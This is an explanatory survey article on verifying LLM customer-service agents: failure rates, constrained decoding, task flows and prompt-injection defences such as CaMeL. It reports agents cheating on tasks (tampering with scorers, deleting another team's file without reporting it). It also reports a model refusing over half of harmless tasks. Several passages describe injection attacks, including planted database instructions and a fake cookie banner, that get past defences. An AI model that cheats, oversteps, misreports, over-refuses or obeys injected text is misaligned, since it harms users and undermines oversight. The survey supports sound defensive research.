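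Adversarial users invalidate the inference in a different way, because they choose the situations. A failure rate from ordinary customers therefore puts no limit on how often a determined attacker will succeed. The security startup Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that the most resistant model in the November 2026 contest failed on 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.997^1000). Real attackers can do better by learning from near misses and reusing whatever works.

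A model update resets n, the number of runs, to zero, because none of the earlier runs used the new model. The customer may not know about the update. *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) used a downloadable model for its benchmark of conversations that go off course, partly because closed models can change while keeping the same name.

### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan has published the broadest recent comparison of rule-breaking by agents, measuring how often they cheat to complete ordinary tasks when no attacker is involved. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache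 deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, but small differences may be noise. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

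The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's test, but on a benchmark that peralice helped to build, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. An airline therefore can't assume that an agent would break its cancellation policy 0.8% or 4.1% of the time. The small model in the earlier airline example broke a rule on 18 of 50 tasks. Fable 5.2 could also behave worse at work than its score suggests, because it is sensitive to being told about a test.

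### Conversations that sound right but skip a step

All of these rates depend on recognising failures, which is hard when everything the agent says sounds reasonable. Burdisso and colleagues use the term "procedural hallucination" for failures in which the agent departs from the process it should follow without saying anything false. For example, it might confirm an apartment viewing before asking which apartment the customer wants to see.

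To build DialFork, they took 24 tasks with written procedures, in areas such as hotels, restaurants and medical appointments. Two copies of the model Gemma4-31B played the system and the user, producing 2,134 conversations that followed the procedure. The researchers then reran each one from four different points, with a hidden instruction telling the system to deviate in one of four ways:

- follow the procedure for a different task
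- skip, repeat or reorder steps
- pursue a different goal
- add a competing aim, such as confirming every detail.

That gives 16 altered versions of each conversation and 36,278 conversations in total. Thirty people rated a sample for conformance without knowing how the researchers had made each conversation. Conversations that followed the procedure averaged 94 out of 100. For three of the four kinds of deviation, the average was 14 when the deviation began at the start and 58 when it began at the last of the four points.

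The researchers tested several ways to find the turn where a conversation first went wrong. The simplest method learned which kinds of turn usually follow one another in correct conversations, and flagged unlikely sequences as they happened. The researchers also gave five language models the whole transcript, with and without the written procedure.

| Detector | Deviations flagged | Average error, in turns | False alarms |
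| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned sequences, checked turn by turn | 93–95% | 1.9–2.2 | 12–16% |
| Language model with transcript | 72–83% | 4.5–6.5 | 10–30% |
| Language model with transcript and procedure | 93–97% | 1.8–2.6 | 17–82% |

The written procedure helped the language models find deviations, but most of the models also raised more false alarms with it. The simple method did about as well without the procedure, but it needed correct conversations to learn from.

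DialFork measures detection. Its system was instructed to deviate, so the results don't show how often agents deviate unprompted. If deviations are rare, false alarms become the main problem. Suppose 1% of an airline's 10,000 conversations deviate, and a detector catches 93% of these with a false alarm rate of 12%. It would flag 93 real deviations and 1,188 correct conversations, so only about 7% of its alerts would be right.

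These detectors also check only the words, so they can miss a breach that appears only in the log, just as the model that graded Im's airline transcripts could.

### State machines inferred from past runs

An open-ended agent comes without a graph of its behaviour, but researchers can infer one from its logs. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) do this in four steps. They reduce each message to a symbol, such as the name of the function in a tool call. They join the sequences of symbols into a tree, then merge all the points whose paths end in the same symbol. Finally, they drop any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only one leading out of a point.

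The resulting machines are small enough to read, with between 7 and 43 states across 12 sets of logs. The one for τ²-bench's airline tasks has 18. They also fit new runs from the same source very well. A single machine built from the τ²-bench logs of four language models could replay every model's runs, which suggests that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of steps more than the choice of model does. Features from the machines also helped predict which runs would fail, so they could be useful for monitoring.

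These state machines are much less useful for proving the airline's rule, because each state records only the most recent symbol. Suppose the agent usually checks the booking, asks the customer to confirm, and cancels after the reply. The machine then has an arrow from "customer message" to "cancel", and it would accept a run that took this arrow without any earlier check. Function names alone also don't show whether the agent checked one booking and cancelled another.

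The last step can make this problem worse because it normally discards transitions seen only once, such as an agent going straight from a flight search to a cancellation. Discarding them is sensible for predicting typical behaviour, but an auditor would want to see those runs.

More logs help only up to a point. Cho and colleagues prove that, if runs are independent and each of r transitions appears in a run with probability at least p, the method recovers all of them with probability at least 1 − δ after this many runs:

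N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

For a coding agent with 51 transitions that each appear in at least 1% of runs, 95% confidence of seeing them all at least once takes about 693 runs. With a single transition, the formula reduces to the 3/n rule, so a step taken once in 100,000 runs would need about 300,000 logged runs for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. The proof also assumes that every run comes from the same source, which is no longer true once the model is updated or an attacker appears.

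Unlike the call graph of a telephone service, a state machine inferred from logs does not limit what the agent can do. On the next run, the agent's loop will still accept a cancellation at any point, even if the state machine has no transition for it.

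## Limiting what a model can express and what data can steer it

The simplest way to stop an agent's loop from accepting a cancellation is to remove the cancellation function from its list of tools. As with the agent that has no refund tool, the proof is that the loop runs only the functions on its list. The proof holds whatever the model outputs, so a model update or a clever attacker doesn't invalidate it.

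The proof depends on knowing what every remaining tool can do. That is easy for a function that looks up one booking, but nearly impossible for a shell, which runs whatever command the model types. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider an assistant that finds and sorts a user's files. With a shell, it could in principle do everything the user might ask, but any file it reads could contain text that leads it to run an attacker's code. They warn that restricting the assistant to a few commands, such as the search command "find", may still leave a way to run arbitrary code, and "find" does have an option that runs other programs.

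A browser causes the same problem. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that a click at a given position could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen. If the airline's agent has a browser logged in to the staff website, the agent can issue refunds from the refund page. Showing that the agent has no refund tool would then no longer prove that it cannot issue refunds.

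Permissions can be much finer than a list of tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels, which for the airline might look like this:

- **Tools:** the agent can see the cancellation function but no refund function.
- **Calls:** it can use the cancellation function only when the current step needs it.
- **Arguments:** it can cancel only bookings that belong to the customer who is logged in.
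- **Data:** it receives the booking without the customer's card number.
- **Delegation:** if it hands part of the job to another agent, that agent gets only the access its part requires.

The limit on arguments is especially useful because it contains the damage from a misread slot. If the model extracts the wrong booking number, it may cancel the wrong one of the user's trips, but it can't cancel another user's trip.

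An agent typically has the same access to every tool whether or not the task needs it, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). Models don't reliably choose the weakest tool that would work. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to use instructions and extra training to get agents to retry a weak tool before moving to a stronger one. This might make agents choose the stronger tool less often, but they can still choose it unless it is removed.

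### Action masks

A tool list usually stays the same for a whole conversation. An action mask can change at every turn. Williams, Asadi and Zweig (2017), in *Hybrid Code Networks*, built dialogue systems in which a neural network chose among a few dozen pre-written actions. On each turn, the network gave every action a probability. Code written by the developer then marked each action as permitted (1) or forbidden (0), and the system multiplied the two and rescaled the result:

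p′(a) = m(a) p(a) / Σ_b m(b) p(b)

Here p(a) is the network's probability for action a, and m(a) is the mark. In one of the paper's examples, a system places phone calls, and the code can forbid a call until the system has identified a number. Suppose the network gives 60% to placing the call, 30% to asking for the number and 10% to repeating the name. Forbidding the call reduces its probability to zero and raises the other two to 75% and 25%.

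Bad training cannot make such a system take a forbidden action. But the mask relies on the developer's record of the conversation, so it has the same weakness as the older systems. If the code matches "Jennifer Jones" to the wrong row of the database, the mask will permit a call to the wrong person.

On artificial restaurant conversations, the network got every reply right with or without the mask, but needed far fewer training conversations with it. On conversations between real people and a restaurant system, it predicted 54.0% of the replies correctly without the mask and 53.1% with it. When the network had richer information about word meanings, the mask lowered its accuracy from 55.6% to 52.7%. A reply counted as correct only if it matched the restaurant system's, so the mask may have lowered accuracy wherever that system broke the mask's common-sense rules.

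Masks also help only when a task has rules for them to enforce. When Williams and colleagues moved on to customer support for forgotten passwords and locked accounts, they wrote no mask because they found that any question could reasonably follow any other.

### Valid output, wrong action

An LLM doesn't choose from a few dozen actions. It writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Constrained decoding applies a mask to each token. The developer supplies a schema, which lists the permitted fields and types of value, or a more general grammar. At each step, software removes every token that would break the rules and rescales the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as:

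P_C(s_t) = P(s_t) / Z_t if token s_t is permitted, and 0 otherwise

Z_t is the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens at that step. If it is zero, the model cannot continue.

This guarantees that a finished output has the right form, but the action can still be wrong. Suppose an airline's agent should transfer a case to a human because the customer has already flown part of the trip, and the schema permits only "cancel_booking" and "transfer_to_human". The model's first token is "cancel" with probability 60% and "transfer" with probability 40%. After "cancel", the next token is "lation" with probability 95%, as the start of "cancellation is not possible", and "_booking" with probability 5%.

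Both first tokens are permitted, so the mask does nothing at the first step. At the second step it removes "lation", which leaves "_booking" as the only way to continue. The results are in the second column of figures:

| Output | No constraint | Masking each token | Rescaling whole outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "cancellation is not possible…" | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| cancel_booking | 3% | 60% | 7% |
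| transfer_to_human | 40% | 40% | 93% |

Every output is now valid, but the chance of a forbidden cancellation has risen from 3% to 60%. I invented these numbers to make the effect large, but the mechanism is real.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes token-by-token masking as myopic because it ignores whether the remaining tokens lead to a sensible output. The last column shows the alternative, which keeps only complete valid outputs and rescales their probabilities. Exact sampling by this method is intractable for a real model and grammar, so researchers approximate it. A simpler remedy here would be a third permitted output that lets the agent reply to the customer in words.

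Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking an answer cannot lower the chance of getting it right, provided the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the schema permits the right answer. If Y* is the right answer, its probability becomes

P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

where the Z's are those along the path to Y*. None of them exceeds 1, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. The airline example obeys this theorem, since the correct transfer stays at 40%. But the theorem treats all failures alike. For an agent, an output that the program can't parse is usually harmless, while a well-formed cancellation takes effect.

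*The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema" and describes it as a concern especially for small models. Lee and colleagues found an example when they forced GPT-5.4-nano to answer maths questions in XML, a common data format. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would go on to solve the problem, and its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points.

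### Whether format constraints lower accuracy

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute over accuracy. It compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON, which most tool calls use, and found that stricter formats generally hurt reasoning more. Part of the drop came from the order of the output. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of words, its JSON responses always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not improve the answer. On classification tasks, where the format narrows the possible answers, JSON did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

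The replies disagreed about the cause. In 2024, according to Nguyen and colleagues, the software company dottxt blamed unfair comparisons between the constrained and unconstrained settings. A year later, Banerjee and colleagues proved that a grammar that allows only finitely many outputs and leaves no room for reasoning reduces what a model can compute.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Some of their results for competition maths in JSON are below, with changes in percentage points:

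| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 88.9% | −0.5 | +2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.8% | +1.1 | +3.0 |

Across all their tasks and formats, Lee and colleagues concluded that most of the loss came from the request. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) found the opposite on the same maths benchmark, where the request accounted for at most 5.2 points and masking caused most of the loss. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because in Lee and colleagues' own results for maths in JSON, enforcement added between 3.5 and 10.9 points to the loss for four of the six open-weight models.

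The newest measurements, by Nguyen and colleagues, cover models with up to 32 billion parameters. Constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when both used the same prompt and expected format. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from schemas that ruled out impossible answers, such as one that required exactly four letters for a puzzle with four words. Constraining the reasoning was riskier. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one model's score by 6.6% on a set of difficult maths problems.

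These findings all support letting the model reason freely and constraining only its final answer. When Lee and colleagues used a second call to put a free-form answer into the required format, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened significantly in two. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a method that switches the mask on partway through a single response, which added fewer than 15 tokens. However, *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that masking made small models take 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on school maths problems.

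The loss of accuracy therefore looks avoidable, and several recent closed models lose almost none. But nearly all of this evidence comes from maths, puzzles and exam questions. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their results to function calling, which is what an airline's agent does.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A schema also doesn't restrict whose instructions a tool call follows. Suppose a third party attaches a note to a booking, with instructions to email the passenger's details to a stranger, and the airline's agent reads it. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will process. The resulting email could fit the schema, and a permission to send email would allow it.

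Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees against such attacks while they depend on current kinds of language model. Their alternative is to build more limited agents, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
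| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Developers must write every action in advance |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to its tool calls before reading any data | Data can still change the contents of a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | A malicious document can get itself misclassified |
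| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | The reader can still return false information |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reader | Data can still change the contents of a call |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't draw on details in that message |

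### How CaMeL works

The best-known design of the "code, then execute" kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a request to message Bob, whose address is somewhere in a chat channel. Simplified, the program is:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", messages)
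send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the program. It never sees the chat messages.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, the reader, finds the address in the messages. It has no tools and can only return a value.
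4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their tags against the security policies, and allows or refuses the call.

The first three steps provide what *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the paths in a program that depends solely on the user's instruction and other trusted information. If a chat message tells the agent to delete every file, nothing happens, because the program contains no such step. This guarantee holds even if neither model recognises the attack.

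An attacker can still influence the values. If someone writes in the channel that Bob has a new address, the reader may return the attacker's address, and the program will send the message there. Only the policies in the last step can prevent this. A policy that refuses any recipient taken from the channel would stop the attack, but it would also block the user's legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted channel. The tags record where a value came from but don't show whether it is correct. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) identifies a separate line of research on how to finish a task when such a restriction blocks the original approach.

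At the airline, the planner could still write a program that cancels a booking without checking whether any of its flights have been flown, and CaMeL would run it unless a policy forbade it. CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, so it offers little protection if the attacker is the customer.

### Task success with and without CaMeL

AgentDojo is a test suite with 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks, along with planted attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues give newer and less flattering figures for a harder arrangement, in which one agent delegates work to several others and each has its own CaMeL. They used a version of AgentDojo adapted for this, and 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Each cell gives the result without CaMeL, then with it:

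| Model | Maintenance tasks completed | Adapted AgentDojo tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% → 82.1% | 86.6% → 73.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% → 67.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% | 1.5% → 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% → 64.3% | 78.4% → 38.1% | 36.1% → 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% → 55.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% | 24.6% → 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% → 20.5% | 27.8% → 13.4% | 2.1% → 0.0% |

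Fable 5 refused more than half of the harmless AgentDojo tasks, possibly because it associated the test with attacks. On the tasks it didn't refuse, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. None of these runs used security policies, so the figures don't account for legitimate work that such policies would block.

Under CaMeL, GPT-5.5 lost 13 points on the adapted AgentDojo tasks with no measured improvement in security, because all 949 attacks had already failed without it. By the 3/n rule, attacks of the same kind could still succeed up to about 0.3% of the time. That bound doesn't apply to attackers who adapt, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which every frontier model proved vulnerable. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore rests on its guarantee against untried attacks.

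Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, make this limitation precise. They call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a final response would solve it whatever the data turn out to be:

⋂_{d ∈ D} S(d) ≠ ∅

D is the set of possible states of the data, and S(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task in state d. Cancelling a flight is data dependent because the right action depends on whether the flight has already been flown. CaMeL can handle this with an if-statement, but only if the planner includes one in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can respond to unexpected data when it reads it.

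Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, lets the planner choose one step at a time. It labels all data by trustworthiness and confidentiality, and hides untrusted results from the planner in variables. If the planner needs information about a hidden result, it queries a reader whose output must fit a schema. Constrained decoding improves security here because a yes-or-no answer, though it may be false, has no room for an instruction. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks with FIDES than with a basic planner, and OpenAI's o1 completed 16% more. Without enforcement, the extra machinery reduced task completion by 6.3%.

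### Gaps in CaMeL and later repairs

CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three CaMeL agents summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database passed safely through the first two agents as data. But the second agent included it in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its trusted user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the tags attached. It stopped every attack in their test but reduced success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

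The interpreter can also miss the influence of untrusted data within one agent. Suppose a program sets "approved" to true, then changes it to false if an untrusted note contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the program skips the change and "approved" keeps its trusted tag, even though its value depended on the note. Peters-Gill and colleagues credit Garby and colleagues with finding this kind of gap, and acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) instead uses a compiler to check the agent's code before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues keep CaMeL's interpreter but also check the whole plan in advance.

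Agents that use a screen are the hardest case. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to them by having the planner write branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a login page or a cookie banner. The planner's programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

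An attacker could still choose which branch the program followed. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner, so the program followed its cookie branch and clicked through to the attacker's site. Every step was in the original plan, so control-flow integrity held. A policy on the click tool would not have helped much either, because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to.

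## Task flows that direct a language model

CaMeL's planner writes a new program for every request, so no person has read the program before it runs. With a task flow, developers write the steps once, in advance, as they did for telephone services. The language model only turns the customer's words into entries in the task state and puts the system's replies into words. Ordinary code does everything in between, including choosing the next step.

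### How Rasa turns messages into commands

Rasa, the company behind one of the chatbot tools that Gatti and colleagues monitored, used to build its systems around a fixed list of intents. Such lists are hard to manage once they contain several hundred entries, and customers often don't say which entry they want. "I lost my wallet" could be a request to block a card or to replace one. Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, describe Rasa's newer design, in which a language model translates each message into a few commands. The commands can:

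- start a flow or cancel the current one
- set a slot to a value
- ask the customer which of several flows they meant
- answer a question from a knowledge base, or make small talk
- hand the conversation to a human.

The developer writes the flows. A simplified version of the one for sending money is:

```
transfer_money:
  collect: recipient
  collect: amount
  action: check_funds
    if too low: clear the amount and ask for it again
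  collect: confirmation
    if no: stop
  action: execute_transfer
```

Suppose a customer writes, "I want to transfer $55 to John." The system handles the message in four steps:

1. The model reads the conversation, the flow descriptions and the current task state. It then outputs StartFlow(transfer_money), SetSlot(recipient, John) and SetSlot(amount, 55).
2. Ordinary code validates these commands and updates the task state.
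3. If the customer has corrected something, changed the subject or cancelled, the code adds a repair pattern, which is a ready-made flow for that situation.
4. The code runs the flow until it needs something from the customer. Here both slots are already full, so it checks the funds and asks for confirmation.

Because the model has the context, the first step is much more capable than an intent classifier. If the system asks whether the customer is travelling in economy class and the customer answers "sadly", the model can set the slot to true. The repair patterns also save developers from writing a branch for every interruption. If a customer asks for their balance halfway through a transfer, the code pauses the transfer and returns to it afterwards.

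This restores something like VUI completeness without requiring anyone to predict what customers will say. Whatever the customer writes, the model can only issue commands from the list, and code specifies what happens after each one. The exceptions are two optional features that let a model write text for the customer, one to answer questions and one to rephrase the pre-written replies. Bocklisch and colleagues warn that a rephrased reply may not keep the original's exact meaning.

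The developers tested the design with GPT-4 on 71 scripted conversations with a bank's assistant. It passed 68, and an intent-based version passed 34. They had used the same conversations as a guide while building both versions, and the scripts vary what customers do more than how they phrase it. The result is good evidence that the design can handle corrections and interruptions, but it is little help in estimating how often the assistant would misread real customers.

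### What a hostile or careless message can still change

Bocklisch and colleagues argue that a malicious user cannot override the business logic through prompt injection, because no command can edit a flow or remove it from the list of active ones. They are right about the order of steps, since no message can make the code jump from asking for a recipient to sending the money.

The slots are less secure because the model interprets the customer's answers. The published flow requires the system to ask for confirmation before filling the confirmation slot, so an earlier message can't fill it in advance. But if the customer then says "no" and the model outputs SetSlot(confirmation, true), the code will follow the flow as written and make the transfer.

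Corrections also complicate the proof. In one of the test conversations, the system asks the customer to confirm a transfer of $100, and the customer replies that they meant $110. The system updates the amount and asks for confirmation again. Suppose a bank wants to prove that every transfer follows a funds check for the same amount. The flow puts the check before the confirmation, but the customer can change the amount after the check, so the bank must also prove that the repair pattern for corrections sends the flow back through it. Developers can replace the default patterns, so a proof for one bank's system may not hold for another's.

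### Genie Worksheets

Genie replaces the flowchart with something closer to the earlier forms of GUS and VoiceXML. In *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), developers fill in a worksheet for each task. It lists the fields the task needs, the type of each value, when a field or the whole worksheet applies, and the actions to run once the fields are full. In a university's support service, for example, the troubleshooting worksheet applies only if the student has chosen "Troubleshoot". A field can also hold the result of a database search, so a customer can ask for a romantic restaurant in New York and book it in the same sentence.

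Each turn has three stages:

1. A parsing model reads the current worksheets and the latest exchange, and writes the changes to the task state as short Python statements.
2. Ordinary code runs these statements and then works through a fixed sequence. It reports the answer to any question, asks for any confirmation that is due, runs the actions of completed fields and worksheets, and otherwise asks for the first empty field.
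3. The code passes the resulting instructions, such as "report this answer" and "ask for this field", to a second model call that writes the reply.

The second call instructs the model to follow the list, but nothing enforces this, so no proof about the code covers the wording of the reply.

Joshi and colleagues recruited 62 people to try either Genie or GPT-4 Turbo with function calling and access to the same databases. Both used the same underlying model. The share of people who achieved their goal was:

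| Task | GPT-4 Turbo with function calling | Genie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserving a restaurant | 54.5% | 91.6% |
| Submitting a support ticket | 0% | 80% |
| Enrolling in courses | 10% | 80% |
| All tasks | 21.8% | 82.8% |

Without Genie, GPT-4 Turbo submitted forms too early in all three tasks, sometimes skipped the required confirmation, and got worse as conversations went on. The differences between the results with and without Genie are too large to be chance, but only about ten people used each system for each task, so the size of the differences is uncertain. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and a current one would probably do much better without Genie.

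Genie's failures may be the more lasting result. Although its policy is code, Joshi and colleagues found that Genie took the right action only 89.2% of the time. Its parser was right 91.4% of the time, and 85.8% in the ticket task, which had the most worksheets. Most of the wrong actions probably occurred because the code followed the policy from a wrong state. To guard against errors, Genie repeats its interpretation of each question and asks for confirmation before any action with side effects, methods that would be familiar to designers of telephone services.

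In *An Auditable Symbolic–RAG–Generative AI Architecture for Goal-Oriented Conversation Orchestration*, González and Díaz (2026) describe a sales chatbot from their company, Mentomy, that records which facts a visitor has supplied. Code prevents a completed item from becoming incomplete again. This rule held on all 119 turns of their test, while the model updated the whole record correctly on 84.9% of them. The rule also means the chatbot cannot record that a visitor has changed their mind.

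### Searching a flow for mistakes

Flows are programs, and developers make mistakes in them. In *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 861 reports from 13 tools for building agent workflows and attributed 783 of them to faults in the workflow's logic. In one incident, an analysis step and a verification step kept passing work to each other with no way to end the loop, and a single run cost $47,000. Turner had found the same kind of fault in the charity hotline, where it would only have frustrated callers.

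Chen and colleagues built a program, APSIS, that translates a workflow into a graph and searches the graph for known kinds of fault before anyone runs the workflow. On 135 faulty workflows, it found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It also found 36 new faults in real workflows.

Only about a quarter of the reported faults, such as a loop without an exit, were visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depended on what the steps do. For example, two steps might write to the same slot at once, so that one value is lost, or a step might ask for confirmation before there is anything to confirm. APSIS catches many of these faults because it adds labels for how each step behaves, and it can search for them only because the developers wrote the steps down. It still misses about one fault in six, so a clean result does not prove that the flow has no faults.

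### JourneyBench: one step and its tools at a time

A developer could also give the model the whole flow as text, without separate software to run it. Two experiments from early 2026 compared these options and reached opposite conclusions.

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduced JourneyBench, a set of 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecoms. The researchers work at Observe.AI, which sells customer-service software. A language model wrote the procedures, and the researchers kept only those that five contact-centre workers unanimously approved. The loan procedure requires an identity check, a credit check and a risk assessment before a decision.

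They tested two kinds of agent. The first had every tool and a prompt containing the full procedure as if-then statements. The second was a state machine that showed the model only the current step and that step's tools. After each tool call, code evaluated a condition such as riskLevel == 'acceptable' to select the next step.

The score for a conversation is strict. If T_exp is the expected sequence of tool calls and T_act is the actual one, then

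score = Σ C_i / Σ E_i if T_act = T_exp, and 0 otherwise

E_i is the number of values that call i needs, and C_i is the number the agent got right. One missing, extra or misplaced call reduces the score to zero. Each cell below gives the average score with the full prompt, then with the state machine:

| Model | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | The customer lacks a detail | Average across domains |
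| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 | 0.564 → 0.717 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 | 0.437 → 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 | 0.253 → 0.578 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 | 0.252 → 0.330 |

When nothing went wrong, the two GPT models followed the procedure as well with the full prompt as they did in the state machine. The state machine helped them when something broke. In one conversation, the customer verification tool returned an error, and the customer asked whether there was an outage in their area. GPT-4o with the full prompt checked, although the procedure required verification first. GPT-4o-mini in the state machine had no outage tool at that step, so it could not check. It followed the procedure, but the customer did not find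 out about the outage.

The state machine did less to keep the contents of each call accurate. Both kinds of agent sometimes used a credit score of 700, an example from the tool's description, when the customer had given 720.

### Dennis and colleagues: the whole procedure in the prompt

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) ran the same comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model. The researchers wrote procedures for booking travel (14 steps), fixing problems with Zoom video calls (14 steps), and processing insurance claims (55 steps). For each procedure, they simulated 200 conversations with the whole flowchart in the prompt and 200 with LangGraph, a popular tool for building workflows as graphs.

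In the LangGraph version, the model received instructions only for the current step. At each branch in the flowchart, an additional model call chose the path based on the conversation. Another copy of Claude Sonnet then graded each conversation from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a grade of 3 or less for completing the procedure counted as a failure.

| Procedure | Failures with the flowchart in the prompt | Failures with LangGraph |
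| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% |
| Zoom support | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% |

The LangGraph agent sometimes ended a conversation too early or repeated questions. In one insurance claim, it asked again for details the customer had already provided and never reached a settlement.

A Claude judge might prefer text that Claude wrote freely, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 regrade all 1,200 conversations. The difference in how natural the agents sounded almost disappeared. The prompt still did clearly better on completing the procedure, using the customer's information accurately and staying consistent. It cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much per conversation, because every call included the full flowchart. Dennis and colleagues concluded that frontier models may no longer need this kind of scaffolding.

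### Routing by code and routing by model

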